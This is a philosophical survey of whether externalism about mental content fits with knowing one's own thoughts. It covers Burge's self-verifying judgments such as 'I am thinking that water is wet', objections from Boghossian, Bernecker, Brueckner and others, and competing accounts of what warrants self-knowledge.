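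In 2005 Burge stated as a principle that anyone who thinks the higher sense must at the same time think the ordinary sense at the bottom of the hierarchy. If he is right, Oscar cannot ascribe the thought to himself without having it, even though the thought is not strictly part of the content he judges. This would be enough for the 1988 argument. But Bice points out that Burge gave no argument for the principle. Burge's formal notation does not explain it either, because its names for ordinary senses are symbols with no parts, so the connection between the two senses still needs explaining.

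Kripke gave more of an argument in a 2008 defence of Frege. If the higher sense were merely the sense of a label such as "the sense of the sentence 'the planetary orbits are circular'", someone could understand "Copernicus believed that the planetary orbits are circular" without knowing what "the planetary orbits are circular" means. Kripke thought this absurd, and concluded that anyone who grasps the higher sense must immediately know which sense it refers to. This rules out cases like Bob's favourite proposition. Strictly, though, knowing which thought a sense refers to is not the same as having that thought, and self-verification requires Oscar to have it.

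Peacocke's version makes this gap easier to see. He had once argued against the infinite hierarchy, but by 2008 he accepted it and held that nobody can have the concept of a concept without having the concept. But a sleeping cook has the concept of chicory without thinking about chicory. So Peacocke's principle ensures that Oscar can think that water is wet, but not that he is thinking it when he makes the second-order judgment.

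Bice proposes instead that the first-order thought contains the sense that refers to it. This would follow from a claim Frege made many times over nearly thirty years, that a sentence such as "5 is a prime number" expresses the same thought as "the thought that 5 is a prime number is true". Bice compares the sense to a map in a shopping mall, which represents the whole mall, including the spot where the map hangs. On this account, nobody can grasp the higher sense without grasping the thought it belongs to, so Oscar's judgment would again be safe. But the proposal depends on a controversial reading of Frege, according to which a single thought can be divided into parts in several ways.

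Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that words keep their usual reference after "believes that". In "Mary believes that John has brown hair, but he doesn't", the word "he" seems to take its reference from "John", and it has to refer to the man because, as Bice notes, senses don't have hair. *Extensionality, Indirect Contexts and Frege's Hierarchy* argues further that recent defences of the principle behind Frege's shift in reference, including those of Burge, Kripke and Peacocke, fall short, and it sketches a Fregean theory without that principle.

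Zimmerman's argument therefore leaves the hierarchy's defenders with something to explain, but it does not show that Oscar's judgment could be false. It can also be used against the hierarchy. Most people find it obvious that nobody can judge "I am thinking that water is wet" without having water's wetness in mind, more obvious than any theory of what words refer to after "that". If a theory of content cannot account for this, that is a reason to doubt the theory.

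### Using the same concepts again

A philosopher can avoid these disputes by claiming only that the judgment redeploys the thought's concepts, which does not require either to be part of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke proposed in 1996 that redeployment entitles people to their self-ascriptions, and Burge also used the idea in 1998.

Peacocke's account of how people know their own beliefs shows how a second-order judgment can be separate from the first-order thought. In an example discussed in *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession*, someone is trying to say who they believe was Prime Minister in 1956. They recall who it was, and that conscious recollection gives them a reason to ascribe the belief to themselves. The recollection comes before the self-ascription and could have occurred without it, but both use the same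 concept of the person recalled.

Redeployment keeps Oscar from mixing up water and twin water, but it is not enough to make his self-ascription true. The thought that Romeo loves Juliet and the thought that Juliet loves Romeo contain the same concepts. A person could have one of these thoughts and ascribe the other to themselves by redeploying only the concepts in the first.

Stubbs treats redeployment as an incomplete answer. He argues that guaranteeing the truth of a belief about one's thought also requires a process that forms the belief and links it to that particular thought. Cogito-like judgments are one candidate for this process, since the act of judging supplies the thought. When a first-order thought occurs on its own and a judgment about it follows, something else has to provide the link.

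Even when the link works, the content is only part of what a self-ascription has to get right. Proust (2000), in *Les conditions de la connaissance de soi*, argues that Peacocke's account secures the same content at both levels but does not explain how a person recognises their attitude or recognises the thought as their own. She describes a mountaineer at 5,000 metres who seemed to see little men marching in step. The concepts of men and marching would have been the same whether he was seeing or hallucinating, so he couldn't use them to tell which he was doing. Proust also discusses people with schizophrenia who report that someone else has put a thought into their minds. They are probably right about what the thought is, but deny that they are the ones thinking it.

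### Containing a content and containing a vehicle

So far "contain" has mostly concerned contents, but the comparison with writing and the language of thought also involve vehicles, the items that carry contents. Suppose someone writes "the meeting is at noon" on a whiteboard and a colleague copies it onto a slip of paper. The two inscriptions have the same content, but if somebody changes "noon" to "one" on the whiteboard, the slip still has the old time. Suppose instead that the colleague writes "Anna says that" in front of the sentence on the whiteboard. The same ink is now both the original sentence and the end of the longer one, so changing "noon" changes both.

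One representation can contain another's vehicle without its content, or its content without its vehicle. The word "cattle" contains the letters of "cat" but not its meaning. Conversely, a ship can fly a single flag to signal that it has a diver down and that other vessels should keep clear, though no part of the flag carries only the first message. Similarly, a brain might carry the content of Oscar's judgment without having a separate part that carries the thought that water is wet.

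Burge's 1988 argument depends on containment of content and on the assumption that Oscar also thinks the part when he judges the whole. It doesn't depend on what in his brain carries the thought, or on whether the same item carried a similar thought a minute earlier. The hierarchy's defenders don't need containment of content in the strict sense if they can establish Burge's principle that thinking the higher sense involves thinking the ordinary one.

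Parent's argument from the language of thought needs more, because its fourth step is about vehicles. It places one mental sentence inside another, and the embedded sentence must also keep its ordinary content. According to the review, Parent thinks he can recast the argument without a language of thought. The 2007 version relied only on the composition of thoughts, so it would not be undermined if the brain turned out to work more like the flag than like the whiteboard.

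Redeployment needs neither kind of containment. Oscar can use the concept of water in a thought and again in a judgment about that thought, with a separate brain state for each. If the first state changed after the second formed, the judgment would still ascribe the old thought, just as the slip of paper would still show the old time.

Whether a judgment shares a vehicle with the thought it is about matters most when a person is trying to report a thought that was already under way. Macdonald's *In My 'Mind's Eye'* (2014) describes a driver on her way home who realises that she has been going over that day's job interview instead of watching the road. Suppose she judges, "I am thinking that the interview went badly." Making this judgment brings that thought to mind, so it is true in Burge's weak sense. But she presumably wanted to report what had been distracting her, and the new thought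 does not guarantee that she has done so correctly. She might have been dwelling on one awkward answer in an interview that she thought had gone well.

If the driver's distracting thought were itself part of her judgment about it, she could not ascribe a different thought to herself. Macdonald calls the view that the judgment contains the thought a "same-order" view. She accepts it for cogito-like judgments but thinks it misdescribes the driver, whose thought was already there before it caught her attention. On Macdonald's account, the thought and the judgment are two states, and the driver's authority comes from a reliable causal connection between them. That connection can fail, so the driver could misidentify her thought without being irrational.

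## Which self-ascriptions are self-verifying, and which are not?

A self-ascription is self-verifying if it could not be false when someone sincerely judges it to be true. Oscar's "I am thinking that water is wet" meets this condition. Most of what people say about their own minds, such as what they believe, want or fear, could be false even when they sincerely judge it to be true.

### Thinking, judging, believing, wanting and fearing

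A year after Burge published his argument, Paul Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) applied this test to several judgments. Boghossian took Burge's example, the thought that writing requires concentration, and varied the words in front of it.

"I am thinking that writing requires concentration" is Burge's best example of a self-verifying judgment, because he uses "thinking" in a weak sense that implies very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgment can be true whatever else is in the thinker's mind. For example, it can be true of a novelist who is also thinking about lunch, consciously or not.

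"I believe that writing requires concentration" fails the test, as Oscar's judgment about his belief in safe tap water did. Making the judgment brings the idea to mind without producing the belief. "I want writing to require concentration" fails in the same way. Boghossian called such beliefs and desires standing states, because people have them even when they are thinking about something else. (A language model's report that it prefers short answers would also describe a standing state.)

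Judgments about one's own fear are not self-verifying, even though a sudden fright, like a thought, happens at a particular moment. Boghossian pointed out that a person can judge that they fear something without fearing it. His explanation was that frights and sudden wants are not "mental performatives". People can put a thought into their own minds by ascribing it to themselves, but they cannot frighten themselves simply by judging that they are afraid. The fear therefore cannot be part of the judgment in the way a thought can.

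"I hereby judge that *p*" is harder to classify. Borgoni counts it as cogito-like, along with "I hereby intend to go to the opera tonight". It may be comparable to "I hereby resign", which ends a job only if it reaches the employer. Suppose a nervous flyer tells himself, "I hereby judge that flying is safe." If he accepts that flying is safe as he makes this judgment, the judgment is true, and he settles the question and reports his answer in a single act. But he may be convinced that he has made up his mind when he is only repeating a comforting sentence. Then he has thought that flying is safe without judging that it is. So "I hereby judge that *p*" is self-verifying only if making it includes accepting *p*.

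"I was just thinking that *p*" is not self-verifying because it is about an earlier thought. According to Boghossian, a judgment about a thought is self-verifying only if the two occur at exactly the same time. If the thought came even a moment earlier, the person could have made the same judgment without having had it. He regarded judgments about thoughts one has just had as central to self-knowledge, because people often notice what they have just thought. Burge's defenders could say that the judgment would have been self-verifying if it had contained the thought. Boghossian answered that this does not explain how people know about thoughts that no such judgment contained.

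His complaint was that Burge had left most self-knowledge unexplained. (He argued separately that self-verifying judgments are not knowledge at all.) Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, agrees with the complaint and notes that no one seems to have disputed the points about standing states and past thoughts. Burge's own estimates of how much he had explained varied. In 1996 he called cogito-like judgments "a significant segment of our everyday mental activity", but two years later he described self-verifying judgments as "just a small sub-class" of the self-knowledge in which people have special authority. Kraay doubts that introspection could settle how common these judgments are, because people are likely to make more of them the more they examine their thinking.

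These limits are a bigger problem for a general theory of self-knowledge than for Burge's case for compatibilism. If the charge is that externalism rules out all armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts, one surviving kind is enough to refute it.

### Right about the content, wrong about the attitude

In 1996 the philosopher Sven Bernecker objected that containment explains how people know the content of a thought but not how they know their attitude towards it. Suppose Oscar stands at the edge of a frozen lake and judges, "I believe that the ice will hold." He is thinking that the ice will hold, and since he is on Earth, his thought is about frozen water. But he may only hope that it will hold. In *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, Bernecker (2009) describes self-knowledge as classifying both the content and the attitude. Containment ensures that Oscar classifies the content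 correctly, but not the attitude.

Kraay argues that it would be a fallacy of composition for a defender to reply that the judgment includes the attitude too. Doubting is part of what Oscar judges when he judges that he doubts the ice will hold, and the content of his first-order thought has to match the content he ascribes. But it doesn't follow that the whole thought, including the attitude, has to match.

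The reply fails because the judgment repeats the content but only describes the attitude. A theatre programme that prints "Who's there?" followed by "(shouted)" contains the actor's line but not a shout. Similarly, Oscar has to think that the ice will hold in order to ascribe a doubt about it to himself, but he needs only the concept of doubting, not an actual doubt. Thinking, in Burge's weak sense, is the exception, because a person who has the content in mind is already thinking it.

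By 1998 Bernecker had come to see this limitation as an advantage. Boghossian had argued that a theory of self-knowledge has to explain why people are sometimes ignorant or mistaken about their own minds. Bernecker replied that Burge's account allows such mistakes, because people can still be wrong about their attitudes. He concluded that privileged access to attitudes was a "Cartesian superstition" that philosophers should give up.

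Kraay finds this a poor defence, comparing it to embracing scepticism because one argument against scepticism has failed. He thinks Bernecker could have answered more simply that Burge's account covers only a narrow class of judgments, and so never implied that people are infallible about everything else. Kraay is right that Bernecker gave up too much. People sometimes mistake hopes for beliefs, but they usually know which they have, and Bernecker's reply doesn't explain how.

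In his 2009 paper, Bernecker proposes a looser standard for getting an attitude right, on which the attitude a person reports need only share its polarity and direction of fit with the one they have. Believing and desiring have positive polarity, while doubting and fearing have negative polarity. Direction of fit is whether the attitude is supposed to match the world, as a belief is, or the world is supposed to match the attitude, as with a desire. Someone who reports hatred as dislike can still count as knowing their attitude, but someone who reports doubt as belief cannot, because doubt and belief differ in polarity.

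The proposal seems too lenient, although it is reasonable to tolerate small inaccuracies. Bernecker treats hoping as a positive attitude with the same direction of fit as believing, so Oscar's mistaken report at the lake would pass the basic test. Bernecker adds further conditions for reports made without inference, including that they must not exaggerate the attitude's strength. It is unclear whether this would exclude Oscar's report, since a hope can be very strong. Yet whether Oscar steps onto the ice should depend on whether he believes it will hold or only hopes so.

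### Can even "I am thinking that *p*" be false?

None of this undermines "I am thinking that *p*", but some philosophers have challenged Burge on that judgment too. In *Externalism and first-person authority*, Gallois (1996) accepted that Burge and Davidson had answered one argument against externalism, but called their accounts of first-person authority inadequate. Sanford Goldberg (2000) questioned whether "I am presently thinking that *p*" is self-verifying.

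In 2002 Sawyer argued that the apparent counterexamples to Burge from Bernecker, Gallois and Goldberg depend on misunderstanding his thesis, which is that certain self-ascriptions are self-verifying because they refer to themselves. This answers the attitude problem, because Oscar's mistaken "I believe that the ice will hold" is not one of the judgments that the thesis covers and so cannot refute it. Burge's account is incomplete, since it doesn't explain how Oscar knows his attitudes, but that doesn't make it false.

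In *Reflexive Transparency, Mental Content, and Externalism*, Bernier tries to construct a more direct challenge, a case in which someone gets the content of her own thought wrong. A woman in a building on the docks sees the front deck of a ship through one window and a pilot's cabin through another. They belong to the same ship, but half of it has been repainted and she thinks they belong to two. She thinks, "This ship is different from that ship." If externalism is true, the ship she is looking at determines the content of her thought, so she has thought, without realising it, that a ship is different from itself.

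She then judges, "I think that this ship is different from that ship." Bernier suggests that these words might now express a less absurd thought, perhaps one about parts of ships. People interpret others charitably and avoid attributing obvious contradictions to them, and he supposes that they interpret themselves the same way. In that case she would have had one thought and ascribed a different one to herself.

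The example is ingenious but has two weaknesses. First, the woman has no reason to reinterpret her thought charitably, because she doesn't know that there is only one ship and so can't see that the thought is absurd. Second, even if she did reinterpret it, Bernier needs her "I think" to refer to the belief that has just occurred to her, so her mistake would be about an earlier thought, as in "I was just thinking that *p*". She would still be thinking whatever she ascribed to herself while she ascribed it, which is all Burge claimed.

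### When the thought comes first

Macdonald uses a case of remembering, as well as the distracted driver, to support her rival picture of two causally linked states. Sam asks Joe which opera he wants to see. Joe is sure there is one but can't think of its name. After a moment he recalls that he wants to see *Aida*, and he judges that he remembers this. Macdonald distinguishes Joe's original desire, his recollection of it, and his judgment about the recollection. The recollection is his reason for the judgment, and she holds that a reason for a judgment must be distinct from the judgment.

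A defender of containment could suggest that the recollection first occurs alone and then becomes part of the judgment, like a sentence on a whiteboard when somebody writes "Anna says that" in front of it. Macdonald rejects this because it doesn't fit how such cases seem to the person. She argues that once the recollection was part of the judgment, its content would seem to Joe to be just what he was thinking at that moment, with nothing to mark it as something that had come to him before he reflected on it. She concludes that the content must occur twice, once in the recollection and once in the judgment.

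That conclusion goes further than her evidence allows. Ink on a whiteboard may be an hour old even if nothing about it shows its age. Joe might remember that the recollection came first, even if it has since become part of his judgment. How the episode seems to him fits Macdonald's account well, but it can't rule out the alternative.

If there are two states, Joe can misidentify the content or the attitude. He might have wanted to see *Tosca* instead, or he might be imagining the desire rather than remembering it. Macdonald expects such mistakes to be unusual. She compares knowing one's thoughts with seeing that a lime is green. She says thoughts typically have the content they appear to have, just as limes are typically the colour they appear to be.

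According to Macdonald, Burge accepted that people can be wrong in cases like Joe's, though not through brute error. He argued that critical reasoning requires people to review their own beliefs and reasons, which they could not do if their judgments about them could be systematically wrong. Macdonald finds this plausible for beliefs, which people are supposed to revise in light of evidence. It is less plausible for idle thoughts, because someone can misreport a daydream without reasoning badly about anything.

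### Answering by looking at the world

*On Always Being right (about What One is Thinking)* (Spicer, 2009) distinguishes knowing what one is thinking from knowing what one believes. Many philosophers explain knowledge of belief by the **transparency method**, on which a person finds out whether they believe that *p* by considering whether *p*. In 1982 Gareth Evans gave the example of someone asked, "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" They can answer by thinking about armies and alliances, just as they would if asked whether there will be a war, without having to search their minds for a belief.

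Antonia Peacocke's *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief* describes the difficulty with this method. The fact that there will be a war is not evidence that any particular person believes it, so it is unclear what entitles someone to move from "There will be a war" to "I believe there will be a war."

Gallois and Alex Byrne treat the move to "I believe that *p*" as an inference from "*p*". Byrne calls it "strongly self-verifying", since nobody can draw a conclusion from a premise without believing the premise. Someone who wrongly concludes that there will be a war, and infers that she believes it, is right about her belief even though she is wrong about the war. Unlike containment, the inference guarantees that she is right about the attitude as well as the content. But Peacocke objects that the inference is very strange. A person who supposes there will be a war, just to see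 what would follow, can't conclude that she believes there will be one. "I believe that *p*" is true because a thinker has judged that *p* instead of merely entertaining it, and the premise "*p*" contains no information about whether she has.

Richard Moran argues that people can tell what they believe by thinking about the world, because their reasoning settles it. He grants that reasoning sometimes fails to do this. A man may review the evidence about a colleague and conclude that she is trustworthy, but still lock his desk whenever she is in the room. If he says he believes she is trustworthy, he may be wrong, and an observant friend could know this better than he does.

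Peacocke proposes that there is no move from judging to self-ascribing that needs justification, because a single mental act can be both a judgment that *p* and a self-ascription of the belief that *p*. She adds that a person who performs a mental act intentionally is aware of what kind of act it is. If so, someone who judges that there will be a war is aware of judging this and not just imagining it. That would help with the attitude problem, but it does not resolve the case of the man with the locked desk, whose conclusion may not match his longer-standing belief. Borgoni argues that the transparency method cannot produce cogito-like judgments, so even if it explains how people know their beliefs, it would not replace Burge's account.

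The method is also less useful for emotions. The closest question about the world to "Am I afraid of this spider?" is whether the spider is dangerous, and people can be certain that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it.

In the table below, "in part" means that making the judgment guarantees that the person has *p* in mind, but not that *p* is the content of the belief, desire or fear they are reporting. For example, a student who says she is afraid of failing an exam may really be afraid of what her parents will say.

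| Self-ascription | State ascribed | Does judging it make it true? | Is the content secured? | Is the attitude secured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am thinking that *p*" | Present thought | Yes | Yes | Yes, since having *p* in mind is enough |
| "I hereby judge that *p*" | Present act of judging | Only if making it includes accepting *p* | Yes | Only if making it includes accepting *p* |
| "I believe that *p*" | Standing belief | No | In part | No |
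| "I believe that *p*", reached by considering whether *p* | Belief that the person's reasoning is supposed to settle | No, but reaching the conclusion that *p* usually does | Yes, for the conclusion just reached | Only if that conclusion settles what the person believes |
| "I want *p*" | Standing or momentary desire | No | In part | No |
| "I fear that *p*" | Standing or momentary fear | No | In part | No |
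| "I was just thinking that *p*" | Past thought | No | No | No, since there may have been no such thought |

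## Is a judgment that cannot be false thereby knowledge?

"I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it. A tourist in Berlin who reads the German version aloud from a phrasebook, thinking she is asking for the bill, says something true but learns nothing about where she is.

The tourist's case differs from Oscar's in that she makes no judgment about her whereabouts. But a person can also believe something that could not have been false without knowing it. Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, calls a proposition infallible for someone if that person cannot believe it falsely, and points out that this takes no special competence. Every mathematical truth is infallible even for an infant. A pupil who guesses that 1,009 is prime has a belief that could not have been false, but she doesn't know that it is prime.

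Philosophers call whatever the pupil lacks **warrant**, or justification. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* compare Burge's examples to "I am here now" and "I exist", and raise the question of whether people who say such things are always justified. Burge answered in 1988 that justification lies "in the character and function of the self-evaluating judgements", not in any background knowledge. His critics asked how the character of a judgment could justify the person who makes it.

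### Inference, observation or nothing

In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian argued that people could know their thoughts in only three ways: by inference from other beliefs, by inner observation, or without any empirical basis. He found fault with all three, at least if externalism is true. Still, he thought nobody could seriously believe that people are ignorant of their own minds. He called the result a paradox and expected one of the three options to work in the end.

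Boghossian thought that people often have no evidence from which to infer their own thoughts. When it occurs to someone that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, they know at once what they thought, before the thought has affected any behaviour they could reason from. He added that, on a common view of justification, a person can justify a belief by inference only if they know that they hold the belief they infer it from. If all self-knowledge came from inference, they would have to infer that they hold that belief from yet another belief, and so on without end.

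Boghossian used an imaginary currency to argue against the idea that we know the contents of our thoughts by observing them. Its coins all look alike, and a coin is worth five or ten cents depending on which mint struck it, so nobody could discover a coin's value by examining it. For the same reason, if externalism is true, Oscar cannot discover a thought's content by examining the thought. Boghossian did not think that giving up externalism would help, because many of its opponents hold that a thought is about water rather than gin because of its causal role in a person's thinking, and nobody can observe a causal role at a glance.

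Boghossian gave "I am here now" as an example of a judgment that needs no evidence. He thought anyone who has the concepts is justified in making it just by thinking it. But he argued that self-knowledge in general requires more than this. People can decide how much attention to give their thoughts. Adults report their inner states better than children do, and everyone overlooks some of their thoughts and misdescribes others. He could explain these differences only by supposing that people are sometimes well placed to gather evidence about their own minds and sometimes not.

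These observations count for little against cogito-like judgments, which people neither get wrong nor get better at. They may not settle the matter for other self-ascriptions either. One question in the lecture notes is where a priori knowledge fits into Boghossian's scheme. Arithmetic seems to be a problem for him, since people make mistakes in it and improve with practice, though not by gathering evidence. His list of options may also be too short. According to *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000), Peacocke sees a "false trichotomy" in the choice between perception, inference and a view on which people's claims about their own minds have authority by default. Gibbons describes another option, in which a pain can justify the belief that one is in pain without serving as a premise. He thinks a conscious thought justifies a belief about itself in much the same way.

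### Telling water from twin water

In papers from 1990 and 1994, the philosopher Anthony Brueckner questioned whether Burge's judgments are knowledge, even if they cannot be false. His objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, relies on **closure**, the principle that people can know whatever they correctly deduce from what they already know. Applied to Oscar, the objection goes roughly like this.

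1. Suppose Oscar knows from the armchair that this thought of his is the thought that water is wet.
2. He can deduce that it is not the thought that twin water is wet.
3. By closure, he can know from the armchair that it is not the thought that twin water is wet.
4. But he cannot know this from the armchair, because he could not tell the two thoughts apart.
5. So he does not know from the armchair that it is the thought that water is wet.

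In 1750 Oscar has no concept of twin water, so he cannot carry out the deduction in step 2. Boghossian thought this made no difference. If many forgeries are in circulation, someone has to be able to rule out that a coin is counterfeit before they know it is genuine, even if they have never heard of counterfeit money.

Step 4 works only if the twin thought is a realistic possibility, so philosophers add **slow switching**. Oscar travels repeatedly between the two planets without noticing, and each time he stays long enough for his word "water" to change its content. When he says "water is wet", he could then easily have been expressing either thought.

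In 1994 Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens pointed out that even then Oscar is in a better position than a driver surrounded by barn façades. If the driver were looking at a façade, she would still believe it was a barn, whereas if Oscar's thought were different, his self-ascription would change with it.

This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer Brueckner. Suppose two countries both call their currency the dollar, and every banknote bears the words "this note is worth one dollar". The words are true on every note, so a traveller who can't tell which country issued her note can be sure they are true and still not know what the note will buy.

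Boghossian drew a stronger conclusion from switching. Suppose Oscar learns today that someone has been moving him about, and he cannot tell whether yesterday's thought was about water or twin water. Boghossian argued that if Oscar has forgotten nothing, he cannot have known yesterday either, even though he could have made a self-verifying judgment about the thought at the time.

Brueckner himself later replied that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know there is a barn nearby and then lose that knowledge by entering a county full of barn façades. Burge answered that memory can preserve the original content, so Oscar still knows what he thought, though he cannot say how it differs from its twin. Either reply seems enough to block the inference that if Oscar doesn't know something today, he didn't know it yesterday.

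### What the relevant-alternatives reply concedes

The usual reply to Brueckner extends the point about barns and façades. To know something, a person has to rule out only the **relevant alternatives**, the ways of being wrong that are real possibilities in their circumstances. Being moved between planets is not a real possibility for ordinary people. The reply is plausible, but it concedes more than it may seem to.

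This account does not provide comparative knowledge. Oscar may know that he is thinking that water is wet, but he does not know by reflection alone that his thought is about water rather than twin water. Most compatibilists accept this, and some think that nobody should have expected such knowledge.

The reply also makes self-knowledge depend on luck. If somebody really is switching Oscar, the twin thought becomes a relevant alternative and he stops knowing what he is thinking. Peter Ludlow argued that milder switches happen all the time. His examples include "chicory" and "pragmatism", the second of which stands for similar but different doctrines in different philosophical circles. Ted Warfield replied that even frequent switches would show only that externalism and self-knowledge do not go together in the actual world, not that they are inconsistent. That is correct, but if externalism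 is true and such switches are frequent, actual people would still often fail to know what they are thinking.

Goldberg found another problem with the relevant-alternatives reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Descartes thought he could know what he was thinking even if an evil demon was deceiving him about everything else. If the reply is right, deception about the world can take away this knowledge too.

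Yet Oscar's cogito-like judgments remain self-verifying throughout the switches. If he knows what he is thinking when he is safe at home but not when someone is moving him about, the guarantee that these judgments are true cannot explain the difference, because it holds in both cases.

### Entitlement and critical reasoning

In *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), Burge and Peacocke debated where the warrant comes from. Burge called it an **entitlement**. Larkin quotes him as defining this in terms of "operating in an appropriate way in accord with the norms of reason". People can have an entitlement without being able to state the norms or explain how they meet them.

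Burge traced the entitlement to critical reasoning, in which people assess their reasons as reasons. A juror who wonders whether she has good grounds for thinking the defendant guilty has to make judgments about what she believes and why. If she were not entitled to those judgments, her review could not make her verdict more reasonable. But such reviews do make verdicts more reasonable, so she must be entitled to them. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) calls this entitlement "environmentally neutral", because externalism concerns what makes a thought the thought it is, while the entitlement concerns a person's knowledge of it. Burge held that Oscar keeps his entitlement throughout the switches, though it is not obvious why he should.

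Peacocke asked whether people are entitled to their self-ascriptions because critical reasoning needs them, or whether critical reasoning can use the self-ascriptions because people are already entitled to them. The second seems more natural. A surgeon needs clean instruments, but the steriliser is what makes them clean. Larkin similarly objects that if critical reasoning requires warranted self-ascriptions, they must have warrant, but they might have it because a reliable mechanism produces them, an explanation Burge wanted to avoid.

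Larkin also argues that Burge's principle would justify far too much. Burge held that self-ascriptions can contribute to critical reasoning only if they are immune to brute error. Suppose a rational woman, while reviewing her beliefs, judges that she believes there is a table in front of her. If that judgment has to be true for her reasoning to work, then her reasoning also requires the belief about the table. By the same principle, she would be entitled to that belief too, without looking at the table. Burge has a fairly good answer, which is that her review requires her to have the belief but doesn't require the belief to be reasonable, since she may be about to give it up.

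It is also unclear how much of this applies to cogito-like judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the entitlement as Burge's account of what warrants them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead assigns it to other self-ascriptions, such as those about standing beliefs. On the second reading, Burge thinks cogito-like judgments are justified in the way "2 + 2 = 4" is. Their content is a reason for itself, and a person who understands it needs no further justification, other things being equal.

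If the second reading is right, Peacocke's question does not apply to the cogito-like judgments, but whether they are knowledge then depends largely on what counts as understanding them. The tourist in Berlin plainly lacks that understanding. Oscar's case is less clear. Quassim Cassam has suggested that someone who has undergone slow switching may not understand their own thought well enough to know it.

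The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the more practical concern that self-verifying judgments give people only a "hollow" self-knowledge, because they do not prevent simple logical errors. Suppose that Oscar, after years on Twin Earth, has the concepts of both water and its Twin Earth counterpart. He recalls that he swam in water as a child, observes that there is water in his glass, and concludes that he once swam in what he is about to drink. The content of his word "water" changes halfway through the argument, and he could make a true cogito-like judgment about every step without noticing the change.

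By 2011 Burge no longer based the entitlement on critical reasoning alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also appealed to particular psychological abilities, such as a kind of memory that preserves a content for later use.

### Reliability and direct access

Gibbons and the philosopher Jessica Brown look for the warrant in reliability. According to a **reliabilist**, a belief has warrant if the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to know anything about the process. Mulnix (2011) explains in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* that, on this view, people can have a justified belief without access to the internal states that justify it. For Gibbons, the process is the one by which a belief inherits its content from a conscious thought. He thinks philosophers can establish its reliability by reflecting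 on what conscious thoughts do.

Cogito-like judgments meet the reliabilist's standard easily, perhaps too easily. A reliabilist can deny that the pupil knows that 1,009 is prime, because guessing about numbers often leads to error. But a cogito-like judgment is true even if it results from a guess, hypnosis or a blow to the head. Every way of forming such a judgment is perfectly reliable, so reliability cannot distinguish good ways from bad ones.

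Other critics think that reliability is not enough for warrant. Boghossian adapted an example from Laurence BonJour about a man called Sam, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so, and some scientific evidence that he has no such power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, although news reports and television pictures place the President in Washington. The reports turn out to be an official hoax and Sam is right, but he still seems unreasonable for believing it.

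Oscar is normally better off than Sam, since he has no evidence against his self-ascriptions. But suppose someone tells him about the switches. Goldberg argued that Oscar then recognises two live interpretations of "I am thinking that water is wet" and has nothing to help him decide between them, so it is doubtful that he knows what he is thinking. His judgment is still just as reliable as before. Brueckner replied that Oscar might lack only the comparative knowledge that most compatibilists had already given up.

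In *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, Larkin advises externalists to claim only that introspection is reliable in the actual world, and to drop the claim that it is immune to brute error. This would extend the reliabilist account to ordinary self-ascriptions of beliefs and fears, though the account would no longer rely on Burge's guarantee.

Zimmerman proposed instead that a self-ascription has warrant because the first-order state is directly accessible to the person in it. He explained accessibility in functionalist terms, by what the state does. Roughly, an accessible thought puts a person in a position to ascribe it to themselves without looking for evidence.

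Such an account has to establish that people have direct access to the content of their thoughts. In Boghossian's example, a man with a coin in his palm has direct access to the coin but not to its value. Similarly, a person could have direct access to the vehicle of a thought without having access to its content. Zimmerman could answer that the self-ascription redeploys the concepts in the thought and so includes its content. That seems right, but redeployment then explains much of what he used access to explain.

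### Seeing that the judgment cannot be false

Goldberg and Parent suggest a stricter condition, under which a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the person making it is also aware, at the time, that it is self-verifying.

A case Willard-Kyle discusses gives this some support. In it, a friendly demon will make a coin land whichever way a person believes it will. Someone who knows about the arrangement can reasonably believe that the coin will land heads. Someone who knows nothing about it and has a hunch that it will land heads is just as certain to be right, but is only guessing. The two differ only in whether they know about the guarantee, and that knowledge is what Goldberg and Parent add.

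Willard-Kyle also argues that knowing a belief would be true if held does not always make it reasonable to hold. Some self-fulfilling beliefs about one's own beliefs would undermine others that were well-founded. "I am thinking that water is wet" seems not to do this, so his argument does not count against Goldberg and Parent here. A bigger problem for them is that hardly anyone has considered whether their own judgments are self-verifying. A seven-year-old who says she is thinking about dinosaurs appears to know what she is thinking. Awareness that a judgment is self-verifying may be one way for it to become knowledge, but it cannot explain how she knows what she is thinking.

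Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, argued that accounts like Burge's show at best that a person knows she is thinking "water is wet", not that she knows what she is thinking. She is like the traveller who is certain that her banknote is worth one dollar.

Parent's solution is that whether someone knows what something is depends on their purpose. If a sceptic challenges Oscar to name one truth of which he is certain, he can offer "I am thinking that water is wet", and for that purpose he knows what he is thinking. If his purpose is to tell water from twin water, he does not. This fits how people use "know what", since a guest may know what wine she is drinking well enough to ask for another glass but not well enough to order a case. It also confirms that being certain a judgment is true is different from knowing its content.

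### What each account asks of the thinker

Reliability is the weakest requirement. The process has to produce true beliefs, but the believer need not understand the process or have any idea that it is reliable. There does have to be a belief, however. The tourist's sentence would be true every time she read it aloud, but she had no belief about where she was that could have warrant. Direct accessibility is almost as weak a requirement, because it depends on how a person's states are connected and not on whether the person has thought about the connection.

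Goldberg and Parent's account needs a thinker who can reflect on a judgment and see why it could not be false.

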